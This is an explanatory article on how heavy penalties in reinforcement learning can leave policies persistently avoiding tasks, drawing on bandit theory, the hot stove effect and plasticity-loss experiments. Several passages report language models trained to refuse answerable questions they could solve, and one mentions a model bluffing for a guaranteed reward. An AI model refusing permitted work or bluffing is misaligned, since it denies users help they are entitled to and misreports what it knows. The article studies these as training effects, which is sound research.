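# Can Heavy Reinforcement Training Leave Lasting, Task-Specific Aversions in Learned Policies?

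## What a lasting aversion in a trained policy would be

Reinforcement learning trains computer programs by trial and error. The program acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure changes the program so that actions with higher rewards become more common. Developers often use negative rewards to discourage mistakes. A lasting aversion would be a side effect of this practice in which the program keeps avoiding a family of tasks after the penalty has gone and attempting them has become worthwhile. The word "aversion" describes only behaviour here, so a program that keeps declining arithmetic problems in this way has an aversion to arithmetic whether or not it has any feeling about them.

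*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) shows how such avoidance can begin. Bottman and Oblomkov trained a small language model on grade-school word problems, which it could answer with a number or "I don't know". A correct number scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong number incurred a penalty. Before this training, the model abstained on 2% of problems and was right on about 70% of those it answered. After a hundred training steps with a penalty of about 9.4, it abstained on at least 99% of 500 new problems in each of two runs. It abstained even on the problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

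Under that scoring rule, abstaining was better than answering everything. A model that is right 70% of the time can expect 0.70 − 0.30 × 9.4, or about −2.1, for each answer, against 0 for "I don't know". Bottman and Oblomkov left the penalty in place, but suppose a developer now lowers it to 1 and continues training. With the same accuracy, an answer would earn 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 on average, so answering would be the better choice. If the model still writes "I don't know", it has a lasting aversion. No particular number of steps marks the point at which avoidance becomes lasting, but a reasonable yardstick is a second copy of the model that had the small penalty from the start. If the first copy still abstains more than the second after further training, the earlier penalty has had a lasting effect.

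### Policies, rewards and advantages

Training changes the policy, which is the rule that gives each possible action a probability in a given situation. For a language model, the situation is the question and the action can be a whole response. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) explains the two main ways of improving a policy. Value-based methods train a neural network to predict how much reward each action will bring, now and later, and the policy takes the action with the highest prediction. Policy-gradient methods change the probabilities directly. They make an action that led to a high reward more probable, which makes the alternatives less probable because probabilities add up to one.

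Policy-gradient methods usually subtract a baseline from each reward, such as the average reward in the same situation. The difference is called the advantage. The update makes an action more probable if its advantage is positive and less probable if it is negative. In the mathematics experiment, the baseline was the average reward over eight responses to the same problem. Suppose that five responses are "I don't know", with a reward of 0 each, two are right, with a reward of 1 each, and one is wrong, with a reward of −9.4. The average is about −0.93, so the advantage is about 1.93 for each right answer, −8.48 for the wrong answer and 0.93 for each abstention. The update therefore makes abstaining more probable, even though it had a reward of 0.

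The source of the training data also affects what happens after a penalty ends. On-policy training uses only actions that the current policy produced and discards them after each round, so a learner that has stopped attempting a task gets no evidence that the task is now rewarded. Off-policy training can also use actions from earlier versions of the policy, which it typically keeps in a replay buffer. An off-policy learner may therefore still have old attempts to learn from, but they carry the old penalties until newer data replace them or someone rescores them.

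Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network, usually on a narrower set of tasks. It can use reinforcement learning or examples of good responses. The penalised training of a language model and any later attempt to repair the damage are both normally fine-tuning, so their effects depend on the network they start from.

### What makes a reward negative

The sign of a reward means little by itself. If the developer in the example adds 10 to every reward, "I don't know" earns 10, a right answer 11 and a wrong answer 0.6. No reward is negative any more, but the group average also rises by 10, so every advantage stays the same and the model would still learn to abstain, as it did with the original rewards.

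The same reasoning applies to longer tasks if their length is fixed. In a game of exactly T moves, adding c to the reward for each move adds Tc to every policy's total, so the best policy remains the best. *Relative Value Learning* (2026) gives a short proof of the corresponding result for tasks that never end, where a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. Adding (1 − γ)c to every reward in such a task raises the value of every situation by c and leaves all advantages unchanged.

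De Asis, Elsayed and He (2026) point out in *Extending Differential Temporal Difference Methods for Episodic Problems* that in tasks that can end early, however, subtracting a large enough constant from every reward makes it optimal to finish as quickly as possible, and adding a large enough one makes it optimal to prolong the task. An agent that quits a penalised task at the first opportunity may therefore be acting optimally under its current reward. Quitting counts as a lasting aversion only if it continues after staying has become more rewarding than quitting.

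A constant shift in reward can also change how an agent learns without changing the best policy. In *Optimistic Curiosity Exploration and Conservative Exploitation with Linear Reward Shaping*, Sun, Han and colleagues (2022) studied value-based agents, whose networks typically begin by predicting values near zero. If every reward is shifted downwards, the actions the agent has tried soon look worse than those it has not, so it moves on to the untried ones. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, a negative shift made the agent learn to reach the exit much faster. Blanket negative reward can therefore increase exploration, at least in this class of methods.

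A policy has a reason to avoid a task when attempting it yields less expected reward than the alternatives, especially a safe way of opting out. With a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −λ for a wrong one, answering has a positive expected reward only if the chance p of being right satisfies p − (1 − p)λ > 0, or equivalently p > λ/(1 + λ), which is known as Chow's rule. A penalty of 1 puts the threshold at 50%, and a penalty of 9.4 puts it at about 90%. During training in the mathematics experiment, the model's accuracy on the problems it still answered rose only to between 77% and 80%. Answering every problem would have had a negative expected reward, but answering the ones it always solved would very probably have had a positive one.

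Changing the payoff for declining also changes the same gap. *Abstain-R1* (2026), a study of models trained to recognise unanswerable questions, varied the penalty for abstaining on answerable ones. With no such penalty, the model refused many more answerable questions and its accuracy on them fell sharply. A penalty of 1 gave higher accuracy and fewer false refusals than a penalty of 0.5. The larger penalty made the model less avoidant because it applied to abstaining. It is therefore hard to interpret a claim that training was "harsh" without knowing the payoff for declining.

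### Four outcomes that look alike

A policy may still earn little on a task after the penalty is gone, and the score alone does not show why. The policy may decline the task. It may attempt the task and fail, either because it has lost the skill or because the skill is still present in the network but the responses that would succeed have become improbable. Or it may learn more slowly than it should, so that a task worth relearning remains unlearned. Each possibility typically produces its own pattern of measurements, though more than one can hold at once.

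| Outcome | Attempt rate | Accuracy when an attempt is forced | Training needed to do well |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy declines the task | Low | High | Little, if the training supplies attempts |
| The policy has lost the skill | Normal | Low | About as much as a network that never had the skill |
| The policy has the skill but rarely shows it | Normal | Low | Much less than a network that never had the skill |
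| The policy learns slowly | Any | Any | More than a control network given the same training |

The simplest measure is the attempt rate, the share of tasks on which the policy makes a real attempt when it is free to decline. It needs care when the policy can opt out in several ways. An agent may stand still, end the episode or choose an easier task, and a language model may give an answer too vague to be marked wrong.

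An experimenter can test whether a policy that declines a task could still succeed at it by removing the option to decline. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action*, did this with a language model that first chose whether to answer or refuse and then, if it chose to answer, wrote the answer. They trained it with a penalty for errors on a mixture of trivia questions, some of which it usually got right and some of which it usually got wrong. On 500 separate questions of the easier kind, the median probability of answering fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it had kept the knowledge. For most of the 500 questions, the forced answers were accurate enough to show that answering had a higher expected reward than refusing throughout, so Chow's rule does not explain the refusals.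 The result therefore shows avoidance that reduced the model's own reward, but because Che and colleagues never removed the penalty, it does not show that the avoidance would outlast it.

Retraining can distinguish a lost skill from one that has only become improbable, which forcing an attempt cannot do because accuracy is low in both cases. Psychologists use "savings" to mean faster learning of something apparently forgotten, and machine learning researchers have adopted the measure. *Lost but not erased* (2026), a study of speech models and a forgotten language, trained finished models on that language and tested them every 100 steps to estimate when each passed a chosen level of accuracy. If a penalised policy passes such a level much sooner than a network that never had the skill, the penalty suppressed the skill, but if it takes just as long, the penalty probably erased the skill.

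The result of a relearning test depends on the comparison and the kind of retraining. According to *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (2026), some studies compare relearning with the learner's own earlier progress, others with the learning of different associations, and others with models that never saw the material. The last comparison is the most useful here. A policy may relearn a task faster than it first learned it because it has since improved at related tasks, which would not show that the old skill survived. On-policy reinforcement learning will also be slow for any policy that rarely attempts the task, even if its skill is intact. Giving every model the same worked examples removes that difference.

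Researchers call slow learning "plasticity loss". In *Plasticity Loss in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Klein, Luther and colleagues (2024) define it as the difference between the trained network's error after training on a new task and a freshly initialised network's error after the same training. For a large language model, a fresh network is a poor control because it has not learned language. A copy saved before the penalised training is more informative.

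An agent may also fail to improve because it isn't trying the right actions, even if its network can still learn. Nikishin, Oh and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Plasticity Injection*, separated the two causes in Atari games by adding new trainable weights to a stalled agent without initially changing its behaviour. In Phoenix, the agent's final score doubled, which suggests that its network had lost the ability to learn. In Assault, the new weights made no difference. Progress required an action that had not mattered earlier in the game, and the agent had not discovered its use. A penalised policy that no longer attempts a task could closely resemble the agent in Assault, with a network that would still learn from attempts if the policy made any.

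### What would make an aversion task-specific

To show that an aversion is task-specific, an experiment needs a control family of tasks that received the same amount of training, with similar initial success and the same way of opting out, but without the heavy penalty. Otherwise, low attempt rates on the penalised family might have another cause, since long training might have made the policy cautious about everything or reduced its ability to learn anything new. A task-specific aversion would reduce attempts on the penalised family but not on the control family. It also helps to swap the two families in a second set of runs, since one may be easier to recover than the other.

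There is good evidence that training effects spread from one kind of item to another. Bottman and Oblomkov also trained a model to judge whether short computer programs were correct or buggy, rewarding it for finding a bug and showing an input that exposed it. In one run, they trained it only on buggy programs. After 30 steps, the model called every buggy program in the test set buggy, but the share of correct programs it called correct had fallen from 80% to zero.

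The silence that Che and colleagues observed spread in a similar way. When they repeated the training without the reward signal from the hard questions and changed nothing else, the median probability of answering the easy questions stayed at 1.000. The penalties on hard questions had therefore made the model stop answering easy ones. Only a test on quite different tasks could show how far this avoidance extended.

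Showing that the penalty was the cause requires a control policy as well as a control task. The control policy starts from the same network and receives the same training on both families, but without the heavy penalty. The relevant measure is how far the penalised policy falls below the control policy on the penalised family, minus how far it falls below it on the control family.

Matching the amount of training may not be enough, because the two policies can end up with different skills. In another of Bottman and Oblomkov's experiments, a model could either bluff for a guaranteed reward or attempt a checkable answer for a reward 1.39 times as large if it was valid. Three runs from the original model ended with honest answers on 20% to 47% of the test items. Three runs from a version first trained with rewards only for valid answers ended at 78% to 82%. At the start of these runs, 77% of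 the second version's attempts were valid, against 66% of the original's, so an attempt was worth an average of 1.07 times the bluff for the second version but only 0.92 times for the original. The same reward therefore made trying worthwhile for only one of the models, and comparing attempt rates alone could make this difference in skill look like a lasting effect of earlier rewards on willingness to try.

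## Why a penalised action may stop being tried

On-policy training uses only the actions the policy itself takes, so the policy can keep avoiding an action after the penalty for it has ended, even if the policy has kept its skill and its network can still learn. A model with one choice and one adjustable number is enough to show this and to calculate how long the avoidance lasts.

### A single choice between attempting and declining

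Suppose a policy either attempts a task, for a reward r, or declines it, for a reward of 0. It attempts the task with probability p = 1/(1 + e^−v), where v is its preference for attempting. This function, the sigmoid, turns any number into a probability. A preference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a large negative preference gives one close to zero.

The expected reward is rp. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), so a small increase in v changes the expected reward at the rate r·p(1 − p), and a policy-gradient method moves v in proportion to that rate. If t stands for the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates, and each step is small, then

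dv/dt = r·p(1 − p).

The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when the policy tries the action half the time (p = 0.5) and about 0.001 when p is 0.001. The same reward therefore changes the preference about 250 times more slowly once the policy has almost stopped trying the action.

Since p(1 − p) equals 1/(2 + 2cosh v), the equation can be integrated exactly from v = 0 to give sinh(v) + v = rt/2, where sinh(v) is (e^v − e^−v)/2 and cosh(v) is (e^v + e^−v)/2. With a reward of −10 for 100 units of training time, the right-hand side is −500, which gives v ≈ −6.89 and p ≈ 0.001. The attempt probability falls mostly at the start, reaching 10% after 1.3 units and 1% after 11. The other 89 units only lower it to 0.1%.

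If the reward now changes to +1, sinh(v) + v rises from −500 to 0 at half a unit per unit of time, so the policy takes 1,000 units of time to return to attempting the task 50% of the time. Going from 0.1% to 1% takes about 892 of those units, going from 1% to 10% takes 95, and going from 10% to 50% takes only 13. A developer who gave up after 500 units would have a policy that attempted the task 0.2% of the time. A second copy that had received +1 from the start would attempt it 99.9% of the time by the time the penalised copy got back to 50%.

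In this model, only the product of a penalty's size and duration matters, so a reward of −1 for 1,000 units would have left the policy in the same place. The recovery time is that product divided by the later reward. The model also treats reward and punishment symmetrically, so a policy that had earned +10 for 100 units would need 1,000 units at −1 to return to 50%. This symmetry disappears once the policy has to learn from individual actions.

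### What sampling adds

The equation describes the average update. In practice, each update to v uses the reward from a sampled action. Under the standard rule, which *Small steps no more* (2025) analyses for any number of actions, an attempt changes v by the learning rate times (1 − p)r. Declining gives a reward of 0, so without a baseline it leaves v unchanged.

After the penalty in the example, the policy attempts the task about once in a thousand choices. It has a 36% chance of making no attempt in the next thousand, and the new reward has no effect until it makes one. Over-rewarding an action is much easier to correct, because the policy keeps taking the action and soon receives the lower reward.

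Chance also matters while the penalty is in force. With a learning rate of 1, the 100 units are 100 updates. The first attempt usually comes within a few updates, lowering v from 0 to −5 and p to 0.7%. It is the only attempt in slightly more than half of runs. In nearly all the others, a second attempt lowers v to about −14.9 and p to about one in three million. Two runs with identical rewards would therefore sometimes need vastly different times to recover. Smaller learning rates, or updates that average over many actions, keep individual runs closer to the smooth curve.

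Garg, Tosatto and colleagues (2022), in *An Alternate Policy Gradient Estimator for Softmax Policies*, studied policies in this condition, which they call sub-optimally saturated. Their simplest test was a bandit, a problem in which actions bring immediate rewards and have no later consequences. One of the three actions had an average reward of 1 and the others 0, and the policy began with a chance of about one in 22,000 of choosing the best. With the usual update, it learned nothing useful in 1,000 steps. It also learned nothing with the exact average gradient, so the failure did not depend on bad luck. When a policy is nearly certain to choose one action, both the average update and its random variation shrink towards zero, so the policy has little chance of moving away from that action.

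A value-based agent can stop trying a penalised action altogether. If the penalty has lowered its estimate for attempting the action to −10, and its estimate for declining is 0, it never attempts the action again, so the estimate for attempting never changes. Developers usually avoid this by making the agent choose at random with a small probability ε. If each new reward moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards that reward, it takes 23 attempts that each earn +1 to raise the estimate above zero. With two actions, the agent makes those attempts in about 460 choices if ε = 0.1, and in about 4,600 if ε = 0.01.

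Many training schedules also reduce ε over time. If ε falls as 1/t, where t counts the agent's choices so far, the agent will certainly make its 23 attempts eventually. But the expected number of attempts grows only with the logarithm of time, so it would reach 23 only after about 10^20 times as many choices as the agent had made when the penalty ended. If ε falls as 1/t², the agent may never attempt the task again.

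### Baselines that make a policy commit or hesitate

The baseline also affects what the policy goes on to try. A baseline is usually included to reduce the gradient's variance, and it leaves the average gradient unchanged. *Beyond variance reduction* (Chung, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) showed that it also affects learning in other ways. The variance is a quadratic function of the baseline, so two baselines equally far above and below the minimum-variance value give equal variance, and any difference in learning between them must have another cause.

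One experiment compared baselines 0.5 below and 0.5 above the minimum-variance value on a bandit with rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0, starting from a policy with only a 0.6% chance of choosing the best action. With the lower baseline, policies quickly settled on one action, which in some of the 15 runs was the one worth 0.7. With the higher baseline, every run reached the best action, though learning could be slower.

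The explanation is the sign of the advantage. If the baseline is low, most actions have a positive advantage, so whichever action the policy tries becomes more probable and the policy tries it again. Chung and colleagues call this committal behaviour. With a high baseline, most actions have a negative advantage and become less probable after the policy tries them, which slows the policy down but makes it less likely to get stuck.

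The same pattern appeared in a maze of four rooms. The agent started in one room, the two adjacent rooms held goals worth 0.3 and 0.6, and the furthest room held a goal worth 1. Policies trained with lower baselines became predictable sooner and tended to earn less. With the baseline lowered by 1, agents ended up with a policy that reached no goal within the time limit. Policies trained with higher baselines earned more but kept some randomness and did not fully converge on the best route.

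This explains why uniformly negative reward can increase exploration. With a fixed baseline, subtracting a constant from every reward has the same effect as raising the baseline by that constant. Every action the policy tries then scores below the baseline, so probability moves to the alternatives. Sun and colleagues saw a similar shift in value-based maze agents. A sudden fall in reward can also increase exploration. In another experiment, Garg and colleagues trained agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill and swapped the left and right actions halfway through. After the swap, the agents' value estimates still predicted a return of about −200, but the actual returns were much lower. An agent with a modified update, which responds more strongly when the baseline is too high, then became more random and recovered, while an agent with the usual update and the settings that had worked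 best before the swap did not.

A penalised task with a safe alternative is different because only one of the options scores below the baseline. In the attempt-or-decline example, declining earns the baseline of 0, so nothing pushes the policy away from it. A lagging baseline could make this worse, because if it still reflected earlier penalised attempts, it would be negative and every decline would score above it.

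### When a policy can settle for good

Whether avoidance can become permanent depends on how much the algorithm changes the policy after each action. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, compared the plain policy gradient with the natural policy gradient, a faster variant that, in the bandit case, divides each update by the probability of the action taken. The natural gradient is the prototype for TRPO and PPO, two widely used training algorithms. With exact gradients, it approaches the best policy exponentially fast. When it learns from its own sampled actions, with positive rewards and no baseline, it has a nonzero chance of settling on any action, including the worst.

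Their explanation uses the committal rate, which is how fast the probability of choosing any other action shrinks if the policy happens to choose the same action every time. If the probability shrinks like 1/t, the policy will still choose something else eventually, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If it shrinks faster, for example like 1/t², the sum is finite and the policy may repeat the same action for ever. The plain gradient gives exactly the 1/t rate, and the natural gradient without a baseline gives a much faster one. Mei and colleagues proved that, for a broad class of algorithms with no advance information about which actions are good, converging faster than 1/t always carries some risk of settling on the wrong action.

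A small change to the running example shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose the penalty has left p at 0.001, and attempting now earns 1.1 while declining earns 0.1. The gap between the rewards is still 1, so attempting is still the better choice. But with the natural gradient, a learning rate of 1 and no baseline, each decline lowers v by about 0.1. The probability of an attempt shrinks so fast that the policy has about a 99% chance of never making one. Subtracting the policy's average reward, about 0.101, makes the reward for declining slightly negative. Each decline then raises v by about 0.001, so the policy eventually makes an attempt.

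*The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) proves that, in general, the natural gradient with a baseline converges to the best policy with probability 1 if certain conditions hold. The baseline must be the true expected reward of the current policy, which a real agent can only estimate. If rewards are noisy, the learning rate must also shrink in a particular way as the policy becomes more certain. In tasks with several situations, training must be able to start from all of them. The baseline works by making updates less aggressive. As one action comes to dominate, the average reward approaches that action's own reward, so repeating it barely raises its probability further. The variance of the updates is unbounded with or without the baseline.

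These guarantees allow very long delays. In a simulation from the same paper, a policy with 20 actions began with an 88% probability of choosing the second-best and took about eight million updates to move to the best. The proof also bounds the remaining loss of reward, and this bound is larger the lower the best action's probability ever falls. For a policy that starts with p at 0.001 and then earns 1 for attempting and 0 for declining, the noisy-reward version of the bound does not rule out complete failure until after at least 15 million updates. Actual recovery could be much faster, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

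The plain gradient needs no such baseline. Mei, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Gradient Succeeds for Bandits*, showed that under it an action's probability never falls faster than 1/t, so the policy tries every action infinitely often. *Small steps no more* extends the result to every constant learning rate, provided that no two actions have the same average reward. A policy trained with the plain gradient therefore doesn't stay trapped permanently, but escaping can take longer than any practical training run. Chung and colleagues found that such policies could remain stuck near a poor action when the baseline was negative.

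These proofs mostly concern policies with a separate preference for each action. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) extends the guarantee to policies whose actions share features, under conditions on the features and rewards. No comparable guarantee covers large neural networks, where training on other tasks could raise or lower the preference for the penalised action even if the policy never tries it.

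### The hot stove effect

Denrell and March (2001) described the same problem in people and organisations in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*. They called it the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. Someone who underrates an option avoids it and so doesn't discover the mistake. Underestimates therefore last longer than overestimates, which are corrected as the person keeps choosing the option. Denrell and March proposed this as an explanation for caution that doesn't rely on a dislike of risk or change.

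Earlier theory assumed that learners avoid an option completely after a bad impression. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proved that choosing it less often is enough to bias their beliefs. In his main example, a learner draws two payoffs from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If their average is positive, the learner draws ten more, and otherwise only one more. The learner's overall average is then −0.141 in expectation, and 58.7% of learners end up with a negative average. Ten later draws dilute an early average of +1 to 1/6 in expectation, but one later draw dilutes an early average of −1 only to −2/3.

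The learner in this example weighs every observation equally, so the bias comes entirely from the number of observations and disappears in the long run if sampling continues. Even ideal Bayesian learners, who account for sample size, still have some of this bias. Their beliefs are right on average, but with normal distributions most of them are below the average.

The bias also grows with the spread of the payoffs. In Denrell's example, a standard deviation of 5 makes it five times as large. On tasks that a policy sometimes gets right, a heavier penalty for failure increases this spread as well as lowering the average reward. With 70% accuracy and a reward of 1 for success, raising the penalty from 1 to 9.4 raises the standard deviation of the reward from about 0.9 to 4.8. Early impressions become noisier, so more learners will start with a bad impression that they then fail to correct.

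Experiments have produced similar traps in people. In *The limits of learning*, Rich and Gureckis (2018) define a "learning trap" as a false belief that remains stable despite extensive experience. In one of their tasks, summarised by Bordalo (2025), participants repeatedly decide whether to open a package. Opening a blue square package costs a point, opening any other earns a point, and leaving a package alone earns nothing. Participants who saw only the outcomes of their own choices mostly attended to one feature, while those who saw every outcome attended to both. Someone who avoids everything blue, for example, never discovers that blue packages of other shapes are safe. If there are two colours and two shapes, and all four combinations are equally common, that person earns an average of 0.5 points per package instead of the 0.75 earned by avoiding only blue squares.

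Nothing in this task is random, so bad luck cannot explain the result. *The Attentional Learning Trap and How to Avoid It* (Rich and Gureckis, 2015) notes that earlier work had generally traced the hot stove effect to a single option with uncertain payoffs. The trap it describes depends on generalisation, because the learner extends a correct lesson about one kind of item to others and then misses the experience that would reveal the mistake. A learner with a task-specific aversion may likewise avoid tasks that never carried a penalty because they share whichever feature it happened to notice.

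More exploration helps people avoid such traps, but it exposes them to more losses. In *Children are more exploratory and learn more than adults*, Liquin and Gopnik gave children and adults a task in which avoiding losses could lead to the wrong conclusion. Preschoolers and young schoolchildren explored more than adults and so learned the task's true structure better. The adults' caution was reasonable if they only wanted to avoid losses.

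### High penalties without a way out

A high penalty can also stall a learner that has no option to decline. In *The RL Perceptron*, Patel, Lee and colleagues (2023) analysed a very simple neural network that makes a series of yes-or-no decisions and receives a reward if all are right and a penalty otherwise. An untrained network gets 13 decisions right by chance only once in 8,192 episodes, so without a penalty it hardly learns anything at first. A moderate penalty speeds up this early learning because failures then change the network too.

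A higher penalty creates another resting point, where learning stops with poor performance. Patel and colleagues found a range of penalties with both a good and a bad resting point, in which a randomly initialised network very probably ends up at the bad one. Above that range, only the bad one remains. Learning also slows as the penalty rises towards the range. The difficulty depends on the length of the task, and when episodes are short enough, no penalty produces both resting points.

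The bad resting point exists only while the penalty applies. Without it, the equations for this task have only one resting point, where performance is good, so the network would start to improve again, although slowly if it rarely succeeded. The result explains how a penalty can prevent learning, but it does not by itself predict a lasting aversion.

*Zero Collapse* (Kumar, Areyan Viqueira and Greenwald, 2026) studies a case in which the poor behaviour does persist, even though another behaviour would earn more. Its agents bid in repeated auctions. A bid above 5 won and a bid below it lost, and an agent that lost every auction in an episode earned exactly zero. Winning bids were more profitable the closer they were to 5, so learning lowered the agent's bids towards 5, and one overly large update could then push them below it. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, makes no update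 from a batch of episodes with zero reward unless it uses a baseline.

All agents started with bids around 10, well above the threshold. REINFORCE agents with the lowest of three learning rates improved briefly and then collapsed in all three runs. At one learning rate, all three runs of an actor-critic agent, which also learns to predict future reward, improved substantially, then fell to almost zero and stayed there for the rest of training. Losing was a safe option that revealed nothing about the alternative, like "I don't know" in Bottman and Oblomkov's mathematics experiment. Here the agents ended up losing even though they could have earned more throughout by winning with profitable bids.

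Limiting the size of each update kept REINFORCE at high reward in every run. A learned baseline made training more stable at some learning rates, but it could not guide the policy back to profitable bids once they had become very rare. Some actor-critic agents still collapsed with smaller updates. Near one collapse, Kumar and colleagues found errors in the value estimates that made losing bids look better than winning ones.

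Lack of sampling may not be the whole explanation. The networks that collapsed used an output function whose slope is zero for negative inputs, which can block learning even when a useful reward arrives. Replacing it with a smooth function prevented the collapse at the learning rates Kumar and colleagues chose for their main comparison. Limiting the size of the updates also prevented it, even without this replacement, so step size mattered too.

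### What the theory requires

In the attempt-or-decline model, long-lasting avoidance arises without any damage to the network, because the policy has a safe alternative and samples the penalised action too rarely afterwards. If every update after the penalty instead uses a rewarded attempt, whatever the policy would have chosen, and applies the ordinary update for that action, the preference returns from −6.89 to 0 in about 7.9 units of training time instead of 1,000.

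Chung and colleagues proved a related result for the natural gradient. If a separate rule chooses the actions during training, and the updates correct for the difference between that rule and the policy, the policy converges on the best action with any bounded baseline. The rule may become more selective over time, but the probability it gives each action at step t must fall more slowly than 1/√t. If a penalised network still learned slowly when given many rewarded attempts, the cause would have to lie in the network itself rather than in a lack of sampling.

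## Experiments on networks that lose the ability to learn

A penalised policy might fail to relearn a task even if it attempts the task often, because its network can no longer learn much from the results. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, trace the idea that training can cause this to psychologists who studied small networks in the early 2000s. They trained a network on one set of examples, then added more and continued training. After equal amounts of training on each set, the network made more errors on the added examples than on the original set. More recently, researchers have found severe forms of the problem in deep reinforcement learning.

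### Too many updates on too little data

*The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Nikishin, Schwarzer et al., 2022) tested how much harm a small amount of early data could do. The experiment trained an agent to make a simulated four-legged robot run. It used soft actor-critic, an off-policy method that trains a policy alongside a network that predicts future reward. The standard version makes one update for every transition, the record of a single action and its result. In the heavy priming condition, the agent collected 100 transitions, made 100,000 updates on them and then returned to normal training. After almost a million new transitions, it still had not recovered. Rewards in this task range from 0 to 1, so the damage did not depend on penalties.

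Nikishin and colleagues tested whether an agent like this fails because its bad behavior produces useless data. They trained an agent with nine updates per transition, which performed poorly, and gave its data to a fresh agent with the same settings. The fresh agent quickly approached the best possible performance. The failing agent had therefore collected enough useful data but could not learn from it. The stuck policies in the attempt-or-decline model, by contrast, would recover if they received enough rewarded attempts.

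The effects of heavy priming can sometimes be reversed. Klein and colleagues describe a later method that rescales the reward-predicting network's internal features to a fixed length, and with it heavily primed agents performed as well as unprimed ones. A network trained on a small batch of data tends to overestimate the value of actions missing from the batch. It then trains on those overestimates, so its predictions and weights can grow together. The harm in heavy priming may therefore come from runaway predictions rather than a lasting memory of the first 100 transitions.

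Nikishin and colleagues' remedy was to reset the network's last layers to new random weights at regular intervals while keeping the replay buffer. On 26 Atari games with 100,000 steps of play each, resetting the last layer every 20,000 steps raised a strong agent's typical score from 0.380 to 0.478, on a scale where 0 is random play and 1 is human performance. In simulated robot tasks, resets raised soft actor-critic's typical score from 501 to 656 out of 1,000. Performance dropped after each reset but soon recovered, because the new layers could relearn from the buffer. Performance was much worse when the researchers also emptied the buffer regularly.

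### Returning to an old game

The effect can also occur without overtraining on old data. In *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023) regularly gave their agent new data by switching it between games. They used Rainbow, a value-based agent with settings highly tuned for Atari. It played five games in a fixed order for 20 million frames each, then repeated the sequence. It kept its weights and replay buffer at every switch, but the buffer was far too small to hold anything from the previous visit to the same game, which had ended 80 million frames earlier.

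In most of the games, Rainbow relearned more slowly on each visit and usually finished with a lower score, and in the end it sometimes stopped improving at all. This goes beyond forgetting the game, which would show up as a low score at the start of a second visit. Abbas and colleagues used the learning curve from each game's first visit as the baseline for later visits, because an agent that started afresh every time would match it on average. They saw similar declines with ten games, with visits of 10 or 50 million frames, and with a simpler agent. Each curve averaged only five runs because some experiments took 50 days. The researchers said their results demonstrated that such failures can happen, not that they always will.

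Switching an agent between versions of a single game had mixed effects. In Breakout, performance fell over successive visits to the same version, most in versions that changed how the player could control the ball. In Freeway, the agent recovered faster on each return and did better than before. In Space Invaders, it kept performing well in all but one version. Earlier training can therefore help with one task and harm performance on another, even when the penalties stay the same.

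### On-policy agents and long training

In *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) began by measuring the problem without reinforcement learning, so that the network's behaviour could not affect its data. They trained a network to tell apart two kinds of image, such as cats and houses, from 1,200 examples, then trained it on another pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. According to *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network, which has no hidden layers. The tasks did not become harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

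They then used the on-policy algorithm PPO to train a simulated ant to walk forwards. When they changed the friction of the floor every two million steps, the ant performed well until the first change and then did worse and worse. They also ran the task for 50 million steps without changing the friction or the reward. Performance improved for about three million steps and then collapsed, and after 20 million steps the ant was failing in every episode. A policy can therefore lose a well-rewarded behaviour, and fail to regain it, without any increase in penalties.

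An ant that falls over also collects less useful data, so its collapse does not show how much of the failure came from the network. *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Juliani and Ash, 2024) made a more direct comparison. Its PPO agents collected jewels in small mazes over ten rounds of training. Some kept their weights from one round to the next, while others started each round with a fresh network.

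In one version, each round replaced the 100 mazes with 100 new ones of the same kind. The agents that kept their weights ended up with lower rewards than the agents that started afresh, even though they had already practised on similar mazes. They also earned lower rewards when every round scrambled the layout of the input. When each round added new mazes to the old ones, earlier training improved performance on the training mazes but reduced it on mazes the agent had never seen. The agents that kept their weights had been through more updates, but not harsher rewards.

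### Separating failure to learn from failure to explore

Plasticity injection is another way to test whether the network is responsible for a stalled policy. Nikishin and colleagues froze h, the final layers of a stalled agent's network, and added two identical sets of randomly initialised layers, g₁ and g₂. The agent's prediction for an input x became h(x) + g₁(x) − g₂(x). After that, only g₁ and the network's earlier layers continued to learn. The two new terms cancel at first, so the agent initially behaves exactly as before, and a later improvement is unlikely to come from a sudden change in behaviour that happened to produce better data.

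Trying the injection at different times can also show when a network lost plasticity. In Phoenix, where the injection doubled the final score, the network seemed to have lost plasticity after about 25 million frames. In Space Invaders, injections at 25, 50 and 100 million frames had similar effects, and the agent probably did not lose plasticity until about 100 million. In Robotank, the agent was still improving and the new weights brought no benefit. Across 57 Atari games, agents with injected weights scored about 20% higher overall than agents given other remedies that researchers can apply partway through training.

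The same test could help diagnose a penalised policy that rarely attempts a task. If the new weights made no difference, that would be only weak evidence that the network could still learn, because the injection can fail for other reasons. Juliani and Ash applied it to the final layers of their PPO agents. In the jewel mazes, these agents did worse than agents that simply continued training, even though complete resets had shown that new networks could learn the same mazes better.

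### What changes inside the network

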